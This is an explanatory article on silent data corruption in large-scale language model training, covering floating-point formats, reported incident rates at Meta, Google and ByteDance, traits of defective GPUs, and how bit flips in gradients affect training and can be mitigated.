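# Silent data corruption in large-scale model training and how it is detected

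## How a model is trained on thousands of chips, and what silent corruption is

Silent data corruption (SDC) is an error in which a computer calculates, moves or stores a value wrongly without reporting it, and the program continues with the wrong value. On a single machine, such errors are so rare that most programmers never encounter one. They are more likely during the training of a large AI model, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips' results are combined at every step, and each version of the model is built on the one before, so one faulty chip can alter the whole model without any error appearing in its hardware logs.

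### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the chips hold as matrices. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. This often takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step has the same parts.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by weight matrices and applies some simpler functions to the result. The intermediate values are called activations. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how far those probabilities were from the tokens that came next.

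The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight increased slightly on its own. This calculation needs the activations again. They take up a lot of memory, so many training programs discard some of them and recompute them later.

Each worker (one training process, usually on one chip; the literature also calls it a rank) has by now a gradient from its own share of the text. A communication step, the all-reduce, sums or averages these gradients and gives every worker the same result. The optimizer then changes the weights. A widely used one, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, with *g* for the gradient, *w* for the weight and *η* for the learning rate, it computes:

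*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

The averages *m* and *v* are the optimizer state. The program keeps them and the weights from step to step, but discards the activations and, after the update, the gradients. It periodically saves the weights and the optimizer state to storage as a checkpoint, from which the run can restart after a failure. A wrong value that reaches the weights or the optimizer state therefore goes into the next checkpoint and every later step. The effect on later steps is central to the argument of *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty matrix products.

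### Splitting the work over many chips

Large models do not fit on one chip. Laguna M.1, a model from the AI company Poolside, has 225.8 billion weights. At four bytes each, they fill about 900 gigabytes, several times the memory of one GPU, and the optimizer state takes additional memory. According to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained M.1 on 6,144 GPUs.

Suppose a model with 24 layers is trained on eight chips, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. The four A chips together hold one full copy of the model, called a replica, and the four B chips hold another. The replicas process different text, which is called data parallelism. Inside each replica, chips 1 and 2 hold layers 1 to 12 and pass their activations to chips 3 and 4, which hold layers 13 to 24. This is pipeline parallelism. Chips 1 and 2 also split every weight matrix in their layers in half. Each chip multiplies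 with its own half, and the two then exchange partial results, which is called tensor parallelism.

After the backward pass, A1 and B1 hold gradients for the same slice of the weights, computed from different text. They average these gradients with an all-reduce, as do A2 and B2, A3 and B3, and A4 and B4. A1 and B1 started the step with the same weights and now apply the same gradient, so their updated weights should be identical in every bit.

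Suppose A1 gets one multiplication wrong in the forward pass. A2 receives the wrong value at the next exchange, the error spreads to A3 and A4, and the gradients on all four chips come out wrong. The all-reduce then averages these with the gradients of the B chips, so all eight chips have wrong weights by the end of the step. A1's and B1's weights still match exactly, because both chips applied the same wrong average. If B1 had instead made its mistake in the optimizer update, after the all-reduce, its weights would differ from A1's and comparing the two would reveal the error. Which check can work therefore depends on where in the step the chip went wrong.

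Real runs nest the same divisions at larger scale. For its first Gemini models, Google split each replica across chips within a SuperPod, a group of up to 4,096 chips, and used data parallelism across SuperPods. Poolside spreads the experts in its models over eight GPUs. Experts are parallel sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them.

### How chips store numbers

Chips store most of these values as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign *s*, a group of bits holds the exponent *e*, and the rest hold the fraction *f*. In the two formats that matter most in training, an ordinary value equals (−1)^*s* × 1.*f* × 2^(*e* − 127).

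| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap to the next number above 1 | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | 3.1415927 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 0.0078 | 3.140625 |

Bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as float32 but is much less precise. It halves the memory and speeds up the arithmetic, but small updates can be lost to rounding. For example, adding 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight of 1 gives 1. Poolside therefore followed the common practice of doing most calculations in bfloat16 while keeping a master copy of the weights in float32. The matrix units of modern GPUs similarly multiply bfloat16 inputs and add up the products in float32.

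Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. An all-reduce adds values from thousands of workers, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, notes that the communication software may change the order of addition when a network link fails. Two healthy runs can therefore differ slightly, and anyone looking for corruption has to distinguish these differences from real faults.

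An exponent of all ones is reserved for special values. With a fraction of zero it means infinity, which results when a number grows too large for the format. With any other fraction it means NaN, "not a number", the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Nearly every calculation that takes in a NaN gives a NaN, so these values spread quickly, and training programs commonly check for them. The check is useful, but it misses corrupted values that are still valid numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated lasting defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and found that NaN and infinity made up only 1.01% of some 600 million corrupted values. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

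### What error-correcting memory protects

GPUs in data centres have error-correcting code (ECC) memory. When the chip writes a value, it also stores extra bits calculated from that value, and it recalculates them when it reads the value back. A mismatch means that a bit has flipped in the meantime. The usual codes can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

ECC protects a number between writing and reading, but it can't detect one that was already wrong when it was written. If an adder returns 5 for 2 + 2, the memory stores 5 with valid check bits. Poolside identifies the unprotected parts as the arithmetic logic and the pipeline registers, which hold values partway through a calculation. ECC error counts are therefore also a poor warning sign. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between these counts and wrong results, and clock speeds and temperatures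 looked normal too.

They also rule out ECC-protected memory as a source of the corruption they saw. However, one of the eight faulty machines examined by Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had flipped a single bit of a stored float32 value without triggering ECC. Their paper, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describes another detection system at ByteDance. Memory is an unlikely source of corruption, but engineers cannot rule it out in advance. Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication between chips, and suggest this is because network links carry several layers of checks while the computing units have few.

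### Silent errors, detected errors and crashes

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, sorts the outcomes of a hardware fault into four categories. A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct. It is corrected if a protection such as ECC repairs it. It is a detected unrecoverable error if the hardware detects the problem but cannot repair it, in which case the program typically stops. It is silent data corruption if the output is wrong and the error goes undetected. A crash, in which an illegal operation ends the program, shows engineers that something went wrong. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, about 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

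Silent corruption produces no error when the fault occurs, but it can cause a visible failure later. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which a GPU miscalculated the remainder of a division, producing an impossible token number. A few lines later, the program crashed when it used that number to look up an entry outside the bounds of a table. The error message pointed to code that was correct. Engineers tend to look for a software bug first after such a crash, and at ByteDance they often lost days or weeks that way.

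### Hardware, numerical and software causes

Three kinds of problem can put a wrong number into a model without triggering an alarm, and Poolside encountered all three. The first was faulty hardware. One machine was making arithmetic errors, and the overall size of the gradient jumped to around a million. The same machine had been used in earlier runs, but the activations were smaller then and the symptoms so slight that it stayed in service.

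The second family is numerical failure, in which every chip works as designed but the result is still bad. While Laguna M.1 trained, the scores from its last layer drifted upwards. The program used an all-reduce in bfloat16 to sum one set of that layer's gradients across chips. As the values grew, rounding error came to dominate the sum and destabilised the run. Poolside switched this one all-reduce to float32 and the instability went away.

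The last group of causes is software bugs. Poolside's checkpointing code converted the optimizer's *β* factors to 64-bit numbers on one data-parallel worker, while all the others kept 32-bit ones. The replicas then diverged, slowly enough that ordinary monitoring might never have detected it.

Most work on training studies SDC caused by hardware, and the term without further comment usually means that. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also studies the hardware kind, but lists software bugs among the possible origins of SDC. The cause determines whether an engineer should replace a chip, raise the precision of a calculation or correct the code. Engineers can test for a hardware defect by running the same work on another chip. An error caused by a defect in the first chip disappears, whereas a numerical failure recurs. Most software bugs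 also recur, though one that depends on timing may come and go. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a paper on a tool for finding defective processors, distinguishes an electrical defect in one or a few chips from a logic bug, which every chip of a given design shares. A logic bug would recur on any chip of the same design, so this test could not distinguish it from a mistake in the code.

Hardware faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once, for instance when a particle from cosmic radiation strikes a circuit, and does not damage the chip. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace such defects to manufacturing flaws that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in service, and wear. In the simplest case, a point in a circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. An intermittent fault also comes from a lasting defect,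 but it appears only under certain conditions. For example, a slightly degraded transistor may pass its signal on late. At a low clock speed the signal still arrives in time, but at a higher speed or a lower voltage the circuit picks up the old value.

Definitions of a permanent fault vary. Lei and colleagues call a fault permanent if it recurs on the same GPU, however rarely, and by that definition all the incidents they detected were permanent. One of those GPUs produced a visible error in only one of 50 identical runs of a small model. "Defective GPU" is the safer term for a chip with a lasting fault, however often it makes errors.

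### From processors to model training

Engineers have known of silent errors for decades, but researchers long studied them mostly as chance events caused by radiation. Two 2021 papers, both about ordinary processors (CPUs), shifted attention to defects in particular chips. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes an investigation that engineers at Facebook, now Meta, began in 2018. They tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty CPUs. In their main example, files went missing from a database. The program calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and it skipped some files because it wrongly calculated their size as 0. The machine's logs showed no errors, but the engineers traced the fault to core 59 of one processor. That core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, which is 156,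 though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021) called such processor cores "mercurial" and reported a few per several thousand machines. These cores had passed factory tests, and the paper warned that when an error was silent, a wrong result was its only symptom.

Google then named SDC as a problem in model training in its *Gemini* report (2023), and expected it to affect a run of Gemini's size every week or two. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), also at Google, estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that defective computing chips of every type get past manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow.

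### How to judge a detector

Factory tests and the chip's own checks miss some faults, so the training team has to look for the rest. Five measures describe how well a method finds them.

Coverage is the share of faults that a method catches, and it depends heavily on which faults are counted. Researchers who inject faults on purpose know exactly how many there were, but those faults may not resemble real ones. For example, many injection tools flip one bit at a time, but fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions in Tung and colleagues' circuit-level simulations involved a single bit. Counting real defective chips avoids this problem but leaves out any chip that nobody has caught. The replay system of Zheng and colleagues covered 100% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs and 91% of injected faults, and 91% is the more cautious estimate of its coverage.

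A false alarm is a warning raised when nothing was corrupted. A check that raises one every thousand steps would interrupt a million-step run a thousand times. False alarms are also hard to count. Lei and colleagues received 21 statistical warnings in production and traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults. Three came from different GPUs while models were still warming up and were probably spurious. Another six came from one GPU over a month, but no offline tool could reproduce a fault on it, so it is unknown whether those six were false alarms.

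Delay is the number of steps between the corruption and the alarm. With a longer delay, the team must go further back for a clean checkpoint and loses more work. Overhead is the extra time or computing the method requires. On a run with 10,000 GPUs, an overhead of 1% is equivalent to using 100 GPUs for the whole run.

The last measure of a detection method is whether it identifies the faulty chip. If it detects corruption but can't locate the source, any of thousands of chips could be at fault, and the run may restart with the faulty one still in use.

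These measures trade off against one another. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, monitoring the loss added no overhead, but it caught only 16% of the faults, on average 127 steps late, and never identified the affected GPU. Saving every intermediate value and comparing it with a second copy caught every fault immediately and always identified the right GPU, but added more than 1,000% overhead.

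## Where wrong results come from and how often to expect them

A team planning a training run needs a rough idea of how many corruptions to expect so it can decide how much to spend on detection. Meta, Google and ByteDance have published figures from real runs. Each company counts something slightly different, so the easiest way to compare the figures is to calculate the number of GPU-hours between incidents, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

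### Counts from real runs

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that run, in which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed six of these interruptions, about 1.4%, to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

The percentage is a poor guide for planning because it also depends on how often everything else breaks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that numerical errors and SDC caused 37 of the 678 interruptions (5.5%) in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions in total per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, that makes one numerical or SDC interruption per 1.5 million GPU-hours. This category is broader than Llama 3's, and its 37 interruptions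 came from only seven servers, an average of about five each.

Google's 2023 estimate of one SDC event every week or two is harder to convert to a rate per chip, because the *Gemini* report describes the hardware only as a large fleet of Google's own chips in several data centres. The estimate also predates the automatic replay of suspicious steps that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes.

The most informative count comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues ran their detection system, AEGIS, on production training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. Three led to a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN, and the other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without AEGIS.

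Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is about one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A run on 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so at that rate it would have an incident about every eight days. Incidents became less frequent during the deployment, with 13 in the first half and five in the second. On 10,000 GPUs, that would be one every 5.6 days and then one every 14.6 days. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them. That is plausible, but with so few incidents the drop could also be chance. If the rate had stayed constant, 13 or more of the 18 incidents would still have fallen in the first half about one time in twenty.

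Mitra and colleagues report figures that allow a separate estimate. They put the share of chips at Google that cause SDC at around 1,000 per million, with figures for individual platforms ranging from 318 to 1,857. They also added checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of the running time. On AI chips already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or about one every 45 days on each defective chip. At these rates, a run on 10,000 chips would include about ten defective ones, which together would produce a wrong output every four or five days. This estimate is cruder because it treats the median defective chip as typical and assumes that nobody has removed any of the ten beforehand.

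| Source | What it counts | GPU-hours per incident | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 3.5 million | 14.7 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from SDC or numerical errors | 1.5 million | 6.4 days |
| Lei and colleagues, whole deployment | Incidents found by AEGIS | 1.9 million | 8.1 days |
| Lei and colleagues, first half | Incidents found by AEGIS | 1.3 million | 5.6 days |
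| Lei and colleagues, second half | Incidents found by AEGIS | 3.5 million | 14.6 days |
| Lei and colleagues, visible failures only | Incidents that also caused a visible failure | 11.7 million | 49 days |
| Mitra and colleagues | Estimated wrong outputs | 1.1 million | 4.5 days |

This table should not include the 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months that Zheng and colleagues mention next to the SDC rates from Meta and Google. In the underlying data, from Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 5,506 of those errors were jobs that hung, 442 were slowdowns, and only 148 were NaN values. Even a NaN doesn't prove a hardware fault. Wan and colleagues traced four NaN incidents in large jobs over one month, and one came from the user's code.

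### Estimating a planned run

The expected number of incidents is the number of GPUs times the hours they will run, divided by the GPU-hours per incident. A run on 20,000 GPUs for 60 days uses 28.8 million GPU-hours, so at AEGIS's average rate about 15 incidents would be expected. That falls to about eight with a pool of GPUs as clean as ByteDance's in the second half of its deployment, and rises to perhaps 20 or more with an unscreened pool. The team should also expect to find about 11 defective GPUs, since AEGIS found one per 2.7 million GPU-hours.

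Smaller runs are also at risk. A 30-day run on 1,000 GPUs has an expected 0.37 incidents, or roughly a 30% chance of at least one. This probability is approximate because incidents are not independent. A defective GPU that stays in the run is likely to fail again.

All these estimates are probably too low, because nobody can count undetected corruptions. Meta's six include only corruptions that interrupted the job. At ByteDance, one in six incidents caused a visible failure. If the same were true of Llama 3, there would have been about 36 incidents in those 54 days, although Meta may well have found some of its six by means other than a visible failure.

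AEGIS can also miss faults. To keep its overhead below 1%, it applies its arithmetic checks to only a sample of the calculations, and it doesn't cover some smaller operations at all. Lei and colleagues know of one defective GPU that it missed. The fault occurred outside the model's main layers, and they found it only by examining other evidence, such as unexpected crashes and NaN values. They also periodically replayed whole training tasks to look for missed faults. The losses matched each time, which is reassuring, but a GPU that fails once in many million operations could pass such a test.

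### What defective GPUs have in common

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, all with confirmed faults. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 had crashed live training jobs or produced strange results in them, such as a jump in the loss.

About 25% of the faults appeared during burn-in, the stress testing before a GPU enters service. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% more by six months, and about 40% around a year after deployment. The sample was only 23 GPUs, so the last group is about nine devices.

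Zheng and colleagues take the spread as evidence of ageing. According to the vendor's analysis, long periods of heavy computation put electrical stress on the circuits and gradually change their resistance. Once a GPU had started to fail, its error rate usually rose. Mitra and colleagues instead blame manufacturing defects, some active from the start and others that worsen early in service, because chips at Google usually failed much earlier than wear at the end of their expected life would explain. Of the suspect chips that Google returned to vendors for analysis, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed.

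The timing data cannot settle this, because they record when someone first detected an error, which may be long after the first error occurred. Some of the GPUs that failed after a year may have been faulty all along. Either way, a chip that passes every test at installation can still produce wrong results during a run.

The faults were also spread across many kinds of calculation. A kernel is a single low-level GPU program, such as one matrix multiplication. Four of the 23 GPUs first failed in matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for layers with experts, and three in attention, the part of a layer that lets each token draw on others. Six other kernels accounted for two GPUs each, including one that rescales values, one that computes averages, and one that writes values to a list of positions. A check on matrix multiplication alone would have missed the first error on most of these GPUs.

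Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculation in several number formats on the four GPUs that failed in matrix multiplication. One GPU was wrong only in float32 and another only in float64, a 64-bit format. The other two were wrong in both, and also in 8-bit integers and a reduced-precision variant of float32. All four were correct in bfloat16 and in float16, another 16-bit format. This is probably because circuits for higher precision are larger and more complex, so a defect is more likely to fall inside one. Teams that train in bfloat16 can still be affected, because their master weights are usually in float32. One of AEGIS's GPUs also failed on bfloat16 inputs.

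A fault may not appear even with the right kernel and number format. Zheng and colleagues ran the same float32 matrix multiplication on three defective GPUs with input values of different sizes. Two gave wrong results across the whole range, and the third only for some bands of values. In float64, one GPU gave a wrong answer every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time. The size of the errors also varied, averaging less than 0.001 on one GPU, small enough for later calculations to absorb.

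The occurrence rate is the share of identical repeats in which a defective GPU gives a wrong result. Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact workload that had raised the alarm and measured rates from 100% down to 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. Intermediate rates can be confusing. In one investigation, engineers restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2, behaved normally in runs 3 and 4, and jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, each time at a different step. A software bug would usually fail at the same point. In a similar case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to reproduce a fault that depended on the number format.

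Zheng and colleagues found that defective GPUs had normal ECC counts and temperatures while running, and that their error registers and performance counters looked the same as those of healthy devices. Standard test tools miss many of these GPUs for the same reason.

### Two faults traced to their source

Lei and colleagues traced one AEGIS incident to a single matrix unit. They ran the same multiplication on the faulty GPU and on a healthy one, and compared the outputs, which were tables of 768 by 2,048 numbers. The errors were mostly in groups of four neighbouring values that recurred at fixed intervals. This pattern suggested that one part of the chip was responsible, because a GPU divides a large multiplication among its execution units in a regular way. The engineers then added an instruction that reported which unit had produced each wrong value, and it was always unit 94. When that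 unit did the same calculation on its ordinary arithmetic circuits instead of its matrix circuits, the results were correct.

The second fault was the bit flip in GPU memory that ECC missed. The training program saved a value during the forward pass, and by the time it read the value in the backward pass, one bit had changed from 0 to 1. AEGIS caught the change because the program recalculated part of the forward pass and the two results did not match. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC protection had failed.

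### What a defect does to a number

Few teams can examine 23 defective GPUs, and fewer can trace a fault to one unit. Tung and colleagues instead simulated faults in an NVIDIA GPU. Their model covered only two of the GPU's processor clusters, but it included the individual logic gates, the basic circuits that combine bits. In each simulation, the researchers held one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs, which covered addition, multiplication and matrix multiplication in several number formats. They then compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run. The study took more than three million hours of simulator time.

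| Kind of corrupted value | Share of about 600 million |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Other ordinary value | 48.31% |
| Positive infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN | 0.39% |
| Negative infinity | 0.13% |

Zeros are common mainly because of faults in the control circuits, which schedule work and direct data. Such a fault can stop a calculation from running, which leaves the output memory holding its initial zeros. These faults often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a cluster's output. In real training, the same memory might hold results from an earlier calculation, so the share of zeros could be lower. NaN and infinity are rare because defects seldom set every bit of the exponent to one.

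These shares describe corrupted values, and one simulated fault can corrupt millions of them, so the shares do not measure how likely an incident is to produce a NaN somewhere. On ByteDance's clusters, three of 18 incidents, far more than 1%, had visible effects such as a NaN loss.

Single-bit flips were the minority among the remaining values because a defect in an arithmetic circuit acts while the chip is still computing the answer, and several output bits may depend on the faulty point. A particle strike on a stored number, by contrast, may flip only one bit. If an adder returns 7 instead of 8, the result is off by only one, but all four bits are wrong, since 8 is 1000 in binary and 7 is 0111. The lowest bits of the fraction flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, so many errors were small.

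The wrong values also followed a pattern in memory. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and Tung and colleagues found errors that repeated every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the faulty unit. The errors in AEGIS's matrix-unit case were also regularly spaced. In a model of two trillion weights, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 consecutive weights in one expert had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. A fault that hit one whole thread group could explain this, though the team did not report the exact cause.

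Real defects may not behave like the simulated ones. Mitra and colleagues call this "stuck-at" model grossly inaccurate. Real defects may delay a signal or connect two wires that should be separate. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models exist, but commercial simulators generally do not support them. They argue that the pattern of errors depends mostly on the circuit layout between the defect and the output, which is the same for any type of defect. That argument is reasonable for the pattern of flipped bits. It is less useful for estimating how often a fault appears, because a signal stuck at 0 is always stuck, whereas many of ByteDance's GPUs were wrong only occasionally.

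### Recurring faults and one-off faults

For every incident that AEGIS detected, Lei and colleagues could reproduce the error on the GPUs responsible. Much laboratory work instead assumes that faults are transient. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training quickly, attributes hardware errors to transient faults caused by cosmic radiation, smaller transistors and low voltage. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) likewise simulates transient faults by flipping bits in the instructions of a GPU that is running a language model.

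According to Mitra and colleagues, radiation, unstable voltage and ageing were the main worries in the early 2010s, and defects that factory tests missed seemed unimportant. Engineers have since checked their models of radiation errors against real hardware, but no equally accurate models exist for manufacturing defects. Researchers who want a well-tested model therefore have a good reason to assume transient faults.

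Recurring defects very probably cause most of the corruption in calculations, and transient faults may cause a modest share. Some of the production evidence is biased towards recurring faults. Zheng and colleagues confirm that a GPU is defective by replaying a workload until the error returns. This excludes errors caused by a single particle strike, so their 23 GPUs cannot show how common such strikes are. AEGIS compares a suspicious result with a second calculation, so it can detect an error that never returns. It found no one-off errors among 13 GPUs, but if a fifth of all cases were transient, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time.

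A recurring fault can also look like a temporary one. A diagnostic tool reported a memory fault on one of the AEGIS GPUs. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool reported the same fault. An engineer who had tested the GPU only after the reboot could easily have blamed a cosmic ray and returned it to service.

The evidence on communication is weaker. Lei and colleagues observed no corruption in transfers between GPUs, but AEGIS mainly checks calculations inside each GPU and could have missed an error on a network link. They also periodically replayed whole tasks, which gives some further reassurance, although a small error might not change the loss enough to notice.

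If most faults recur, taking a GPU out of service after its first confirmed error prevents later ones. Checking can also use less compute, because it doesn't have to run all the time. Mitra and colleagues point out that an intermittent check will eventually catch a chip that keeps failing, though some wrong results may get through first.

Some laboratory studies now model lasting defects instead of single errors. Tyagi and colleagues simulate permanent and intermittent defects, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects intermittent faults while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. The difference matters when judging the harm to a model. Training has time to recover after a single injected error, but ByteDance's defective GPUs produced the next error anywhere from seconds to days later.

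## What a wrong number does to the model being trained

A wrong value can disappear within the training step that produced it or affect the model for the rest of the run. The outcome depends mostly on how large the error is and where in the step it occurs.

### One flipped bit

The simplest error is a single flipped bit. Bfloat16 stores a number's exponent in eight bits, numbered 0 to 7, with bit *j* worth 2^*j*. Flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. That factor is 2 for bit 0, 16 for bit 2, 256 for bit 3 and about 3 × 10^38 for bit 7.

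A gradient of 2^−10, or about 0.001, has the exponent code 117, because 117 − 127 = −10. In binary, 117 is 01110101. Bit 3 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 256 and gives 0.25. Bit 6 is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 2^64 and leaves almost zero. Bit 7 is 0, and flipping it gives about 3 × 10^35. A flip can also produce the reserved code of all ones. Numbers from 1 up to 2 have the code 127, so flipping bit 7 turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN.

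Flips outside the exponent do less. A flipped fraction bit changes the number by at most half, and a flipped sign bit reverses it.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports how the effect of a bit flip depends on which bit is flipped. A team at the Technical University of Berlin trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps. In one step out of ten, they flipped one bit in an input to some of the GPU's matrix-multiply instructions. Flips in the sign, the fraction and exponent bits 0 to 2, which change a number's magnitude by at most a factor of 16, made no measurable difference to the final loss. Flips in exponent bits 3 and 4, which change it by a factor of at least 256, raised the loss, and flips in bits 5 to 7 ended in NaN.

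A real defect can produce different errors in the same calculation. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity.

### Making flips shrink a gradient

Numbers of 2 or more have bit 7 set to 1, and smaller numbers have it set to 0. Since most gradients are far below 2, flipping bit 7 makes them enormous. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this danger by multiplying the loss by 2^*k* before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by 2^*k* too, which adds *k* to its exponent code. The program divides the gradients by 2^*k* just before using them, so fault-free training does not change. The scaling is meant to move gradients into a range where more of the important bits are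 already 1, so that flipping one of those bits shrinks the gradient. Even if the gradient shrinks to nothing, training loses only its small contribution to one step.

The table applies this to the gradient of 2^−10, with *k* = 15. The last column gives the value after the program divides by 2^15 again.

| Flipped exponent bit | Result without scaling | Result with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
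| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.000000015 | 64 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^−13 | 4 million |
| 6 | 5 × 10^−23 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 7 | 3 × 10^35 | almost 0 |

Scaling may not help this gradient. Flipping bit 7 is now harmless, but flipping bit 4, 5 or 6 now enlarges the value. Scaling helps a smaller gradient of 2^−25 more, because it moves the gradient to 2^−10, where flipping bit 4 divides the value by 65,536 instead of multiplying it by that much. The best *k* therefore depends on how large a model's gradients are.

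Xia and colleagues choose it by counting the exponent codes in fault-free steps. For each candidate *k* they compute a risk score:

*R*(*k*) = Σ*ⱼ* *P*(bit *j* is 0 after scaling) × (2^(2^*j*) − 1)²

The chosen *k* is the one with the lowest score among those that keep the gradients within the format's range. Across nine values of *k*, the score's rank correlation with the measured damage was 0.87 for one model and 0.65 for another, and the chosen value was 15 for both. The same *k* also seems to work for long stretches of training. On saved versions of Pythia-1B, a public model, the best *k* changed early in training, but 15 remained close to the best from step 4,000 to step 78,000. A value of 13 then worked until the end at step 143,000.

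To test the method, the team trained versions of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights. In nearly every step, they picked ten values and flipped four random bits in each, about half the time in the forward pass and half in the backward pass. Without protection, the final loss was higher than in a fault-free run by 0.017 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. With loss scaling alone, the gaps fell to 0.0003 and 0.0011. Loss scaling doesn't protect the forward pass, so faults in the backward pass must have caused at least 95% of the increase in loss.

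When the team corrupted 100,000 values per step, scaling alone could not keep the gradients finite. Their full system, which also recomputes part of the forward pass, kept the final loss within 0.0007 of the fault-free run.

### From an activation to the weights

In the forward pass, a wrong activation soon spreads to the other chips in its replica, but normalisation layers limit its size by rescaling each token's values to a standard overall size. One enormous value therefore can't keep growing from layer to layer, although it can shrink the token's other values towards zero. The activation is discarded at the end of the step, so it can affect the weights only through the gradients.

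An error in the backward pass directly corrupts the gradients. In the Berlin experiments, the norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared values) was normally about 2. Faults injected into the backward pass sometimes raised the norm to between 100 and 10^19, or to infinity. Faults in the forward pass never caused such a jump. Almost all the faults that raised the final loss were also in the backward pass.

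The all-reduce then spreads the error to every replica, but it also divides the error by the number of replicas. With 1,000 replicas, an error of 10 in one gradient value shrinks to 0.01, which training can probably absorb. An error of 3 × 10^35 shrinks to 3 × 10^32, which is still far too large.

Most training programs next apply gradient clipping. If the gradient's norm exceeds a limit, often 1, the program multiplies the whole gradient by the limit divided by the norm. Suppose the limit is 1 and one wrong value equals a million after averaging, while the rest of the gradient is normal. Clipping divides every value by about a million, which leaves one weight with a gradient of about 1 and the others with gradients near zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that step.

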